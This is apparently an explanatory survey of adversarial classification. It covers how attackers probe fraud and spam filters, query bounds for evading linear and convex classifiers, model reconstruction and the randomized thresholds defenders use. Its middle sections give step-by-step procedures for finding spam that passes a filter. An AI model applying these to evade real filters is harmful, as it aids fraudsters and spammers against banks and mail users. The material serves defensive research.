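# The one-shot assumption in adversarial classification: defending against an attacker who probes first and strikes once

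## What does the one-shot assumption say?

Adversarial classification is the problem of telling legitimate inputs from malicious ones when attackers can alter the malicious ones to avoid detection. For example, a fraudster with a batch of stolen card details makes a few purchases of a dollar or two, watches which ones the bank's filter lets through, and then makes one large purchase. Payment firms call the small trial purchases card testing. According to J.P. Morgan's guide for businesses, *What is card testing?*, bots do most of it, and merchants can protect themselves partly by revealing less when a payment is declined.

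Fraudsters test cards mainly to find out which ones still work, but an attentive fraudster also learns about the filter. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, give the example of fraudsters who discover that a huge transaction raises the chance of detection and switch to smaller ones. Spammers and network intruders learn about mail filters and network-monitoring software, respectively, in much the same way.

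Researchers usually model this contest as a single round, though real contests last much longer. They assume that the attacker has finished learning, and that he picks his best input and sends it once.

### Classifiers and detection probabilities

A classifier is a rule that takes an input and either flags it as an attack or lets it pass. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, write it as a function c from a set V of possible inputs to {0, 1}, where 1 means "attacker". Each input v in V is a list of the features the defender looks at, such as the amount and hour of a payment or the words in an email. Many classifiers compute a score from those features and flag every input whose score is above a threshold.

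At any threshold, the classifier can flag a legitimate input (a false alarm) or let a malicious one through (a missed attack). Lowering the threshold reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms, and the two errors are rarely equally harmful. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) penalized spam filters 1 point for each spam message they missed and 10, 100 or 1,000 points for each legitimate message they blocked.

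A defender can also use a randomized classifier, which draws one of several rules from a distribution the defender has chosen. The rule drawn for a given decision or period is called the draw. The detection probability π(v) is the probability that the draw flags input v. If β(c) is the probability of drawing rule c, then π(v) is the sum of β(c) over all rules that flag v.

Suppose a bank flags every payment above a limit and redraws the limit at random each night: $200 with probability 0.5, $500 with probability 0.3 and $1,000 with probability 0.2. The fraudster keeps the money if the payment passes and gets nothing otherwise.

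| Payment | Limits that flag it | π(v) | Fraudster's average take |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | none | 0 | $200 |
| $500 | $200 | 0.5 | $250 |
| $1,000 | $200 and $500 | 0.8 | $200 |

Nothing above $1,000 gets through, so a fraudster who knows π sends $500 and expects $250. A fraudster who also knew each night's draw would match the limit exactly and take $450 on average. In the models discussed here, the attacker knows π but not the draw.

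Dritsoula and colleagues prove that both sides' expected payoffs depend on the defender's mixture of rules only through π, so the analysis can work with π alone. It is also easy to turn a desired π into a working defence. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) does this with a random threshold. The defender draws a number t uniformly between 0 and 1 and flags every input whose π(v) is at least t. An input with π(v) = 0.8 is then flagged whenever t is at most 0.8, which happens 80% of the time.

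### The two phases

Probing means submitting inputs to a classifier, or a copy of it, before the real attack to learn how it decides. In *Classifier Evasion*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues describe an attacker who has a limited number of probes and must then send something as close as possible to the attack she wanted. In their example, a spammer opens a dummy account with a webmail provider, mails variants of an advertisement to it, sees which ones land in the spam folder, and sends her real targets the least altered version that got through.

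In that account probes are expensive. A long run of queries takes resources and arouses suspicion, so attackers spread them over several accounts or slow them down. The one-shot assumption removes all of this friction, and it has three parts:

- The classifier stays fixed from the first probe to the attack. If the classifier is randomized, the draws may change from night to night but the distribution behind them does not.
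- Probing costs the attacker nothing, leaves no trace that the defender uses, and ends before the attack. Probing of this sort is offline probing, and because it is free the attacker carries on until he knows π(v) for every input he might send.
- One attack ends the interaction. The attacker cannot try again after a failure, and the defender has no later round in which to use what the attack revealed.

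If all three hold, the probing phase drops out of the analysis, because it passes only the function π to the attack phase. The analysis treats an attacker who learned π from a million probes the same as one who read it in a leaked document. Dritsoula and colleagues give the attacker a payoff of R(v) if the input passes and R(v) − c_d if the defender flags it, where R(v) is the reward from sending v and c_d is the penalty for getting caught. His expected payoff is R(v) − c_d·π(v), and he only has to find the v that maximizes it.

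Each part of the assumption can fail on its own. A fraudster whose payment is declined may try another card. A bank with a stateful defence, which remembers earlier queries and checks them for patterns of probing, may notice forty one-dollar purchases in a row. The fraudsters in Naveiro and colleagues' example strike many times, breaking a big transaction into many small ones.

Dritsoula and colleagues assume that each player acts once, without knowing how the other has played. They defend this simplification in two ways. First, the payoffs can account for the future, since c_d can stand for the later attacks that a detected attacker loses the chance to make. Second, anyone modelling a long series of encounters would need the solution of the single round as a component. They concede that some behaviour, such as cooperation under threat of later punishment, appears only when the model includes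 repetition.

The first defence applies well to an attacker with something to lose, but less well to one who learns from a failed strike and tries again, because a fixed c_d doesn't account for that learning.

### Three ways of knowing a classifier in advance

How realistic offline probing is depends a great deal on how the attacker gets his knowledge.

The attacker may have his own copy of the classifier. If the defender uses a filter that anyone can download, the attacker can test it on his own machine as often as he likes without anyone knowing. If he has only the training method and some similar data, he can build an approximation and study that, as Nelson and colleagues suggest, though they leave open how much it reveals about the original. It can reveal enough to be useful. The US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) includes attacks that find an evasive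 input using one model and then use it against another. Even a perfect copy of a randomized classifier reveals only the distribution it draws from, and the draw itself stays hidden as long as the defender's source of randomness stays hidden.

The attacker may instead query the deployed system, as the card tester and the webmail spammer do. He can then choose his own test inputs and get answers from the classifier he means to beat. But the defender's system receives every query, so the probing is "unseen" only if the defender doesn't record it.

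The attacker may also collect the system's past decisions. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, study an attacker who fits his own model to a record of inputs and the labels the defender gave them. He can build this record by querying the system or by watching other people's traffic. If he only watches, he adds nothing suspicious to the traffic, but he sees decisions only on inputs that happened to arrive. If few customers ever make a $5,000 purchase at four in the morning, he will learn little from the record about how the bank treats one.

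NIST sorts attackers by how much they know about the system. White-box attackers know everything, black-box attackers know almost nothing and may have only query access, and gray-box attackers fall in between. The one-shot attacker does not fit neatly into these categories, because he must know how often the classifier flags each input but need not know how it works inside.

### Who moves when

In a one-shot game, the defender and attacker each choose once, and their choices determine the payoffs. They may choose without seeing each other's choice, or one may see the other's choice first.

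In simultaneous play, the bank sets its limits and the fraudster chooses an amount without either seeing the other's choice. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other observes the commitment and responds. For example, the bank fixes its mixture of limits, and the fraudster works out the mixture by probing before he chooses $500. A best response is the choice that pays a player most given what the other does, and $500 is the fraudster's best response to the mixture in the table. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. The bank and the fraudster are in one if the bank cannot cut its total losses by changing its mixture and the fraudster cannot raise his average take by changing his amounts.

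The two-phase picture is a Stackelberg game in which the defender moves first. Dritsoula and colleagues instead analyse simultaneous play and look for Nash equilibria. Roussillon and Loiseau think this is sensible when the attacker cannot learn the defender's strategy perfectly. In these equilibria, both sides usually randomize. If the bank always used the same limit, the fraudster would send just under it, and if the fraudster always sent the same amount, the bank would flag that amount. A cautious defender can also play a min-max strategy, which minimizes its worst-case loss without requiring it to predict the attacker.

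### From one adaptation each to finished learning

Dalvi and colleagues were the first to treat adversarial classification systematically as a game. They wanted to find a Nash equilibrium, but the number of possible classifiers and attack plans grows so fast with the number of features that even the best general algorithms could not feasibly compute one. They also doubted that real spammers play optimally, as an equilibrium requires. So they limited the game to a single round, in which each side adapts once and knows all of the other's parameters.

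Their filter starts as naive Bayes, a standard method that adds up the evidence from each word separately, and initially treats its data as untampered. The spammer, who knows the filter completely, finds the set of changes that gets a message under the threshold with the least loss, and makes them if that loss is smaller than the gain from getting through. The filter then adapts by calculating which spam messages the spammer would have turned into each incoming message, and counting their probability as evidence of spam. So a message stuffed with exactly the innocent words a spammer would add becomes more suspicious.

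They tested this on mail from a linguistics list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam. With the false-alarm penalty set at 10 points, plain naive Bayes missed 94 spam messages without tampering and all 481 once the spammer could add up to 20 words per message. The adapted filter missed 93. Its false alarms fell from two to none, because a spammer who always disguises his mail no longer sends the undisguised spam that some legitimate messages resemble. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the recovery was only partial, with missed messages falling from 408 to 164 after the filter adapted.

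These numbers are impressive, but they depend heavily on the order of moves. The spammer disguises his messages on the assumption that the filter makes no allowance for him, and he gets no turn after the filter adapts. Dalvi and colleagues also ran a short experiment with further rounds, in which the spammer refitted a naive Bayes model to the filter's latest decisions each time. In the word-adding version, the two sides never settled into a stable state. The innocent words the spammer added came to look like spam, so he dropped them, they looked innocent again, and the filter's score alternated between two values.

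In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) argued that it is unrealistic to assume the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, since real attackers have to learn about it from prior knowledge, observation and experiment. Their attacker starts with one input that the classifier flags and one that it passes, and can then submit queries. They asked how many queries the attacker needs to find an input that passes and is close to the one he would ideally send, and proved that the number is manageable for several simple kinds of classifier.

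Later game models mostly assume the attacker has already finished learning. Vorobeychik and Li let the attacker observe an infinite sequence of the defender's decisions before choosing what to attack. Dritsoula and colleagues omit the observation and give both players full knowledge of the game's parameters. Roussillon and Loiseau make the defender unsure what the attacker wants, but both players still know the rest. Naveiro and colleagues consider such shared knowledge unrealistic in security, and have the defender assign probabilities to the attacker's aims and beliefs instead.

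Their complaint applies more to the defender than to the attacker. An attacker who has probed enough knows π and can ignore the bank's costs, but a bank choosing π in advance has to guess what the attacker wants.

### Attacks on the training data

All of this concerns evasion, which means attacks on a classifier already in use. It does not cover poisoning, in which the adversary interferes earlier, for instance by planting or altering examples in the training data. NIST distinguishes attacks at the training stage from attacks at the deployment stage, and classifies Dalvi and colleagues' work as evasion. Dritsoula and colleagues classify the same work as poisoning, which seems to conflict with Dalvi and colleagues' explicit assumption that nobody has tampered with the training set.

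Nelson and colleagues point out that when a deployed filter retrains on the traffic it receives, an attacker's queries can degrade the classifier as well as reveal information about it. They leave open whether the attacker could deceive the learner and evade it at the same time. A one-shot model excludes such retraining because it assumes the classifier stays fixed while the attacker probes.

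## What can an attacker learn by querying a classifier?

An attacker who probes a classifier may want to reconstruct the whole decision rule so that he can predict the answer on any input. Or he may only want one input that passes and is close to what he hoped to send. For example, a spammer with a single advertisement needs one version that gets through the filter, and doesn't need to know how the filter treats other emails.

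An attacker can need far fewer queries to find one good input than to reconstruct the classifier's rule. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) cite earlier work showing that, for one broad family of rules, the number of queries needed to reconstruct a rule grows exponentially with the number of features. For the same family, and for attackers who score inputs by a simple function, they find a near-best input that passes the classifier with polynomially many queries, a number that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features.

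A fixed rule either always flags a given input or never does, so π(v) is 0 or 1 for every input v. An attacker who reconstructs the rule therefore also knows π. If the classifier is randomized, the attacker must also estimate how often it flags each input, which takes a different kind of probing.

### Finding one good input

Lowd and Meek assume the attacker has an ideal input xᵃ, such as the email that makes the best sales pitch. A cost function measures how much worse any other input x is for him: a(x) = Σ aᵢ|xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|, where aᵢ is how much a one-unit change in feature i hurts him. Removing the product's name from an advertisement hurts a spammer more than removing most other words, so that feature has a larger aᵢ. The attacker knows the features and his cost function, and he starts with one input that the classifier flags and one that it passes. Each query tells him only whether the classifier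 flags the input he sent.

The minimum cost is the lowest cost of any input that passes the classifier. An attacker gets within a factor k of it if he finds a passing input that costs at most k times as much. If cost is the number of words changed and the minimum is 10, an attacker within a factor of 2 changes at most 20. Lowd and Meek ask for which classifiers some procedure can always find such an input with polynomially many queries.

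Against some classifiers, no such procedure works. Suppose a classifier passes exactly two inputs, and the attacker starts with the one he prefers less. He can find the other only by a lucky guess or by trying every possible input.

Linear classifiers are much easier to beat. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and flags the input if the total exceeds a threshold. Naive Bayes spam filters work this way. When features can take any numerical value, the attacker proceeds as follows:

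1. He takes his flagged input and changes its features one at a time to match the passing one. At some point the answer flips, and the feature he has just changed must matter. This takes at most one query per feature.
2. He adjusts that feature by binary search until he has an input very close to the boundary between flagged and passing.
3. Working from there, he moves each of the other features until the answer flips. The distance a feature has to move reveals its weight relative to the first one.
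4. He picks the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, and changes only that feature in his ideal input until the input passes.

The attacker needs to change only one feature, because changing any other would lower the score by the same amount at a higher cost. The procedure gets within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum cost, for any ε above zero.

In a spam filter the features are usually yes-or-no, since a word either appears or doesn't. Lowd and Meek prove that with such features, deciding whether a given word can ever affect the filter's answer is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient general method. If every change counts equally, the attacker can still find a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes from his ideal spam. He starts from the message that passes and lists how it differs from the ideal. He undoes any difference that the filter will let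 him undo, and swaps any two differences for a single new one wherever the result still passes. He stops when he can do neither. If a passing message with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most helpful change would help more than his two least helpful changes combined, so he could still swap those two for it.

Lowd and Meek tried an optimized version of this on two linear classifiers, a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. Each filter used almost 290,000 features and a threshold that blocked 10% of legitimate mail. The attacker knew only a list of ordinary English words. Lowd and Meek ran each combination of filter and word list 1,000 times.

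| Filter and word list | Median words changed | Median cost relative to minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, 23,000 words | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Maximum entropy, 23,000 words | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Naive Bayes, 1,000 common words | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Maximum entropy, 1,000 common words | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
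| Naive Bayes, 1,000 random words | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy, 1,000 random words | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

No disguise was more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest possible one, well within the guaranteed factor of 2. The shorter word lists cut the queries by a factor of ten or more and lengthened the typical disguise by only a few words. These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a single word that flipped the filter's answer, which were 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy. And 261,000 test emails is a lot for a spammer to send to a dummy account. Lowd and Meek chose procedures that were easy to analyse, and they expected an attacker who knows something about spam to need far fewer queries.

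### From linear rules to convex ones

Nelson and colleagues extend the result to convex-inducing classifiers, for which either the inputs they flag or the inputs they pass form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. Linear classifiers are convex-inducing, and so are anomaly detectors that draw a sphere around normal behaviour and flag everything outside it.

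Suppose the flagged set is convex, and costs add up across features as in Lowd and Meek's formula. The inputs that cost the attacker at most C then form a diamond around his ideal input. With D features the diamond has 2D corners, each of which changes a single feature by as much as a cost of C allows. If he queries the corners and the classifier flags all of them, convexity guarantees that it flags the whole diamond, so any input that passes must cost more than C. If a corner passes, he has found a passing input that costs C. Either result narrows the range in which the minimum cost can lie, and he repeats the test with a value of C inside that range.

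With 100 features, and initial upper and lower bounds that differ by a factor of 1,024, the attacker gets within 10% of the minimum in seven rounds of at most 200 queries, or at most 1,400 in total, without learning where most of the boundary lies. Nelson and colleagues also give a version that uses fewer queries, and prove that in the worst case any procedure needs at least as many queries as there are features.

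The result is weaker when the passing set is the convex one, as with the spherical anomaly detector. The passing input that needs the least change may not be at a corner of any diamond, so the attacker must explore the passing set by random walks. The number of queries grows roughly with the fifth power of D. For 100 features, that is ten billion queries before any constant factors, so the method is efficient only in theory.

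The number of queries an attacker needs also depends heavily on how he measures cost. If cost is the straight-line distance from his ideal input and the flagged set is convex, getting within a factor of 1+ε of the minimum cost takes at least α^((D−2)/2) queries in the worst case, where D is the number of features and α = (1+ε)²/((1+ε)²−1). With 100 features, getting within 10% of the minimum can take more than 10³⁷ queries, and getting within a factor of 2 can take about 1.3 million.

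Nelson and colleagues doubt that their procedures, as they stand, would be easy for attackers to use. The answers to queries may be noisy or only partly visible, and the attacker may not know all the features. To test a set of feature values, he also has to write an actual email that has them, which is often difficult.

### Reconstructing the whole rule

Vorobeychik and Li consider an attacker who fits a model to the classifier's past decisions. They prove that he can reconstruct the classifier's rule this way whenever the defender could learn that rule efficiently.

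A family of rules is efficiently learnable if some algorithm, given enough labelled examples, comes within ε of the lowest error rate that any rule in the family achieves. The algorithm must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ for any distribution of inputs, and its running time and the number of examples it needs must grow at most polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ. If the defender's rule comes from such a family, the attacker can provably reconstruct it efficiently to any accuracy he likes.

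In the proof, the defender has learned a rule h from a family H. The attacker collects inputs together with h's decisions on them and looks for a rule in H that reproduces those decisions. Since h itself is such a rule, the lowest achievable error on his data is zero. The algorithm that makes H learnable works on any data, including his, so with probability at least 1 − δ it returns a rule that disagrees with h on at most a share ε of inputs.

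The attacker has an easier job than the defender. Perhaps no rule in H closely matches the true division between spam and legitimate email, which the defender is trying to approximate, but the attacker only has to approximate the defender's classifier, which is in H if he has guessed the family correctly.

The theorem is consistent with the result that some rules take exponentially many queries to reconstruct. If a family of rules takes that many examples to learn, the defender can't learn it efficiently either.

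Vorobeychik and Li conclude that reverse engineering is easy in practice, and present their theorem as a significant generalization of the work by Lowd and Meek and by Nelson and colleagues. But the share ε is measured on the traffic the attacker collected, and a reconstruction that is wrong on one email in a thousand there could be wrong on exactly the odd, half-disguised emails that interest a spammer. A low average error therefore doesn't guarantee him an input that passes at close to the minimum cost, as Lowd and Meek's procedure does. He should test his chosen input on the real filter before relying on it.

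Vorobeychik and Li tested the theorem on the public Enron email dataset. They trained a classifier, had it label a sample of messages, and gave the sample to an attacker, who used the same learning algorithm to reconstruct the classifier. They tried this with naive Bayes and with a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with as wide a margin as it can. The results broadly supported the theory for both algorithms, but much more strongly for the SVM. They attributed the difference to the SVM being the more effective algorithm, since whatever helps a defender learn from data helps the attacker equally.

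An attacker can also use cruder methods than reconstructing the classifier. In *'Security Theater'*, Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2018) gave an attacker a fixed number of queries and two ways to use them. In the first, he tries random variations on a few legitimate inputs, keeps the ones that pass, and blends pairs of them to produce attacks in bulk. In the second, he queries near the boundary, fits his own model to the results, and uses it to design attacks. A rough straight-line approximation to a curved boundary is good enough, because he can make up for failures by sending more attacks. Across ten datasets, such attacks evaded classifiers on average more than 95% of the time, including classifiers that looked more than 90% accurate to their owners. But this attacker has no ideal input, so anything that passes counts as a success, which is a much lower bar than the one Lowd and Meek set.

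### A random choice between two rules

Suppose the defender has two rules and, for each decision, uses the first with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. The rules disagree on a share Δ of inputs. The attacker sees only the decisions and fits the best single rule he can.

When the defender chooses randomly between two rules, the attacker can predict every decision on which the rules agree. Where they disagree, his best policy is to predict the decision of the rule the defender uses more often, and he is wrong whenever the defender draws the other. His error is therefore Δ·min(p, 1−p), where Δ is the share of inputs on which the rules disagree and p is the probability that the defender uses the first rule. With Δ = 10%, the error is 5% at p = 0.5 and 1% at p = 0.9. Vorobeychik and Li prove that the formula is exact for two rules, while for more than two the corresponding expression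 is only an upper limit on the error.

Two accurate rules can't disagree often. If each is right on 98% of inputs, they disagree on at most 4%, and the attacker's error is at most 2%. A defender who wants to be less predictable has to include a less accurate rule, and Vorobeychik and Li work out when that trade is worth making.

The same effect appeared in the Enron data. Vorobeychik and Li split the features into two non-overlapping sets, trained one classifier on each, and chose between them with equal probability. This made the attacker's reconstructions noticeably worse when the defender had little training data. With more data the advantage faded, because both classifiers became more accurate and therefore more alike, which reduced Δ.

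An attacker who counts how often the classifier flags an input, instead of guessing a yes or no for it, can work out π exactly from a long enough record. For example, if only the first rule flags v, then π(v) = p. The remaining 5% or 1% error comes from the classifier's random choice of rule, and no amount of probing removes it.

### Estimating π(v)

The direct way to estimate π(v) is to submit v many times and take the fraction that are flagged. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, limits how far this average is likely to be from the true value. After n submissions of v, each with a fresh draw, the probability that the attacker's estimate is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this bound to 5% gives n = ln(40)/(2ε²), which is about 738 queries for an error of 0.05 and about 18,400, or twenty-five times as many, for an error of 0.01.

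The attacker needs a more precise estimate of π when his options have similar expected payoffs. At the bank with the nightly limit, for example, a fraudster expects $250 from sending $500 and $200 from sending $1,000. An error of 0.05 in π shifts the first figure by $25 and the second by $50. In the worst case, errors of this size would make him rank the two amounts the wrong way round even after 738 queries on each, though the mistake would cost him only $50 on average.

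An attacker who only wants an input that nearly always passes needs to learn much less. If v passes 59 times in a row on fresh draws, he can be 95% confident that π(v), its probability of being rejected, is below 0.05.

These numbers are for a single input, but the one-shot attacker is assumed to know π for every input he might send. With the same method, estimating π for 1,000 inputs with 95% confidence that every estimate is within 0.05 takes about 2,120 queries per input, or 2.1 million in total. With 30 yes-or-no features there are over a billion possible inputs, too many to test one by one, so the attacker has to exploit some structure, for example by working out which few rules the defender draws from.

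The condition about fresh draws is just as important. The bank redraws its limit only once a night, so 738 payments of $500 on the same night all get the same answer and count as one observation. At one observation per night, the fraudster needs about two years to reduce his error to 0.05 and about fifty to reduce it to 0.01. Each night's limit determines the answer for every amount, so he can learn about all amounts at once instead of repeating the exercise for $1,000.

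If the bank redraws its limit slowly, however, a fraudster can use two trial payments, one of $500 and one of $1,000, to find out which limit is in force that night. A fraudster who then strikes before the next redraw takes $450 on average instead of $250. The one-shot model therefore fits only if the bank redraws the limit between the last probe and the attack.

### Query counts against image classifiers

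Researchers often test query attacks on image classifiers. The attacker alters a picture slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. A mislabelled picture corresponds to an input that passes, and the size of the alteration corresponds to the cost. In the strictest version, called a hard-label attack, the attacker sees only the classifier's top label, which is about as much as Lowd and Meek's attacker sees.

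These attacks now need far fewer queries than early ones did. According to *RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark for measuring robustness, one of the first hard-label attacks took on the order of a million queries per image. Later ones took tens of thousands, then a few thousand, and by 2021 two methods needed fewer than a thousand on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

Recent papers report attacks that use hundreds to thousands of queries. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes hard-label attacks as taking thousands of queries. It reports that after 5,000 queries, its own method's altered images score above 0.99 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. *GreedyPixel* (2025) reports that its attack, when allowed to change individual pixels by any amount, had a 100% success rate with 1,620 queries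 in one comparison and 99.9% with 477 in another. A rival method, BruSLe, used slightly fewer queries in both comparisons but succeeded slightly less often.

Ranking methods on such figures would be a mistake, because the papers differ in how much alteration they allow and in what the attacker sees. *BlackboxBench* (2023) deals with this by running 29 query-based attacks in a common framework and reporting their average and median query counts alongside their success rates.

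The theory predicts these query counts poorly. At the size classifiers commonly use, an ImageNet picture consists of about 150,000 numbers, so Nelson and colleagues' lower bound of D queries would put the worst case at 150,000 or more. Practical attacks succeed with less than 1% of that. Their bound for straight-line distance is even further off. For images from the CIFAR-10 collection, which have only 3,072 numbers each, getting within a factor of 2 of the smallest alteration could take more than 10¹⁹¹ queries.

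Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, find the same gap with a theory of image attacks. Their attacker wants to know whether raising or lowering each pixel value pushes the classifier towards a mistake. They calculate how many random guesses he needs for an even chance of finding a pattern of changes modestly aligned with the best direction. For a CIFAR-10 image, their formula gives about 1.5 × 10¹³ guesses. (The paper prints 1.5¹³, which is under 200 and evidently a slip.) They also cite earlier experiments in which getting the direction right for only the most influential 20–30% of pixel values fooled classifiers more than 70% of the time.

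Part of the explanation is that the theorems cover the worst classifier in a family and require an input close to the best possible. Someone attacking a real image classifier faces one particular network and needs only a change small enough to escape notice. Images also have structure that an attacker can use. Neighbouring pixels tend to matter in the same way, so Liu and colleagues change whole regions together, while Khine and colleagues search a compressed description of the image with far fewer dimensions. Both methods reduce the effective number of features, and the bounds rise with the number of features.

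The theory correctly predicts the general pattern that an attacker can find one good input without learning most of the rule. The practical query counts also depend on the target being fixed. Khine and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both define it as a function that gives the same answer to the same picture every time. Their methods locate the boundary by comparing answers, and a randomized classifier would give contradictory answers there. The attacker would have to repeat queries and average the answers, with Hoeffding's inequality giving the rate of repetition. Lowd and Meek listed noisy classifiers among their open questions in 2005.

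## How should a defender classify when its probabilities are known?

An attacker who has finished probing knows π(v) for every input v he might send, and the defender can't take that knowledge away. But the defender still chooses π, and needs one that works even though the attacker knows it and that doesn't block too many legitimate inputs.

### The defender's two costs

Dritsoula and colleagues set this up as a game between a defender and a single visitor, who is an attacker with probability p and an ordinary user otherwise. Ordinary users send each input v with a fixed probability P_N(v), which both players know. The attacker's expected payoff from sending v is again R(v) − c_d·π(v). The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, and also pays c_fa for every false alarm. If α(v) is the probability that the attacker sends v, the defender's expected loss per visitor is

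p · Σ α(v)·[R(v) − c_d·π(v)] + (1 − p) · c_fa · Σ P_N(v)·π(v).

The first term is the loss from attacks, and the second is the loss from false alarms. Raising π(v) reduces the first if attackers send v and increases the second if ordinary users send v.

The formula depends only on π, not on the individual rules behind it, so the problem is much smaller. With 30 yes-or-no features there are about a billion possible inputs, so the defender has about a billion numbers to choose, one for each input. Choosing a probability for every possible rule would mean choosing about 2 to the power of a billion numbers.

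False alarms cost the defender money without benefiting the attacker, so the players' interests are not exactly opposed. But this cost depends only on π, not on what the attacker sends, so Dritsoula and colleagues can add it to the attacker's payoff without changing which input is best for him. This makes the game zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is always the other's loss. In a zero-sum game, the defender's equilibrium strategy is also a min-max strategy, so the defender's expected loss can't exceed its equilibrium value, even if the attacker is a badly tuned script that sends the wrong inputs.

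### Why the defender should mix thresholds

Lisý, Kessl and Pevný point out in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (2014) that a fixed rule encourages attacks just below its detection threshold. The defender would then want to flag those attacks too, so in most cases of interest no pair of fixed choices by the attacker and defender is an equilibrium.

There are exceptions at the extremes. If false alarms do almost no harm, the defender flags everything. If the rewards are much larger than the penalty for detection, the attacker always sends the most rewarding input, even though the defender will catch him. Between these extremes, the defender does better by making the tempting inputs risky for the attacker without always blocking the ordinary users who send them.

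Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender loses nothing by mixing only thresholds on the attacker's reward, meaning rules that flag every input with R(v) of at least t. The argument goes as follows:

1. The defender never flags an input that the attacker never sends, because doing so would only cause false alarms.
2. If the attacker sometimes sends v and sometimes w, both must pay him equally, or he would drop the worse one. So R(v) − c_d·π(v) = R(w) − c_d·π(w), and the input with the higher reward must also have the higher π.
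3. Thresholds on the reward can produce any π that rises with the reward. The defender gives each threshold a probability equal to the increase in π at that point.

The first step assumes that ordinary users send every input at least occasionally. For inputs they never send, the defender can adjust π to fit the pattern without changing either player's payoff.

The theorem narrows the defender's choice to at most one more rule than there are inputs. It also shows that the defender should combine features according to their value to the attacker. A method that always uses a linear boundary, such as logistic regression, will generally be suboptimal if the attacker's reward is not linear in the features.

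In equilibrium, the defender chooses a threshold at reward r with probability equal to the difference between r and the next lower reward, divided by c_d. The attacker sends each input v that the defender flags sometimes but not always in proportion to how often ordinary users send it: α(v) = ((1 − p)/p)·(c_fa/c_d)·P_N(v). He imitates only the ordinary users whose behaviour would be most profitable for him.

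In one of their examples, a visitor can access a target up to 100 times, and ordinary users average 20 accesses. One visitor in five is an attacker, who gains 1 from each access and loses 120 if detected. The defender loses 140 for a false alarm. Applying their formulas gives a π of zero up to 23 accesses, after which it rises by 1/120 with each further access, reaching 64% at 100.

At equilibrium, a visitor who accesses the target 100 times has a 64% chance of being detected. This already reduces the value of 100 accesses to 100 − 77 = 23, which is what the attacker can get safely with 23 accesses, so flagging more often would achieve nothing against an attacker who optimizes. Dritsoula and colleagues themselves find it somewhat counter-intuitive that the defender lets such a visitor through more than a third of the time. A real defender might still flag these visitors every time, since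 not every attacker optimizes. This would add very few false alarms, because practically no ordinary user would access the target 100 times.

Another of their examples shows the value of adding a feature. The defender first counts only how often a visitor accesses a valuable server, then also considers the share of the visitor's connections that fail, which tends to be high when someone is scanning a network for weak points. The defender does much better while the attacker doesn't know about the second feature. Once he finds out and adjusts, most of the benefit disappears, though the defender still does slightly better than with the first feature alone.

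A significant restriction of the model is that the attacker keeps R(v) even when the defender catches him. Dritsoula and colleagues think this is reasonable for malware in an app store, because the malware has usually made some money by the time the store removes it. They admit it doesn't fit spam filters, since nobody reads a blocked email. It also doesn't fit a bank that blocks payments in real time. The model also uses the same penalty c_d for every attack, whereas the fine for tax fraud, for example, usually depends on the amount.

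### Capping the attacker's gain

Roussillon and Loiseau remove both restrictions by letting the payoff from each outcome depend on the input. The attacker gains U_u(v) if v passes undetected and loses U_d(v) if the defender flags it. His expected gain from sending v is therefore U_u(v) − π(v)·(U_u(v) + U_d(v)).

Suppose the defender decides that the attacker should never expect to gain more than G, whatever he sends. Rearranging the expression above shows that π(v) has to be at least (U_u(v) − G)/(U_u(v) + U_d(v)) for every v. Flagging v more often than that would add false alarms without lowering the cap. Since a probability can't be negative, the cheapest way to enforce the cap is

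π_G(v) = max(0, (U_u(v) − G)/(U_u(v) + U_d(v))).

The defender now has only one number to choose. A low G limits the loss to attacks but requires a lot of flagging, and a high G does the opposite. If a share p_a of requests are attacks, legitimate users send v with probability P₀(v), and a false alarm on v costs C_fa(v), the expected loss per request is

p_a·G + (1 − p_a) · Σ C_fa(v)·P₀(v)·π_G(v).

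The best G minimizes this loss. The loss is convex and piecewise linear in G, so every local minimum is a global one, and a standard linear program can find the best value. Roussillon and Loiseau prove that the resulting π_G is a min-max strategy.

Dritsoula and colleagues' game is a special case in which U_u(v) = R(v) and U_d(v) = c_d − R(v). The formula then gives π_G(v) = (R(v) − G)/c_d, which is the straight line in the example with 100 accesses.

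π_G(v) doesn't depend on how common v is among legitimate users, except through the choice of G. Two $500 payments get the same π if they are worth the same to a fraudster, even if one is at the customer's usual supermarket and the other is at a foreign casino at four in the morning. In the model, the attacker can send any input he likes, so he could just as well imitate the supermarket payment. If imitating it is difficult or expensive, the defender has to give that input a lower U_u. A bank therefore has to put most of what it knows about spotting fraud into its estimates of what each input is worth to a fraudster.

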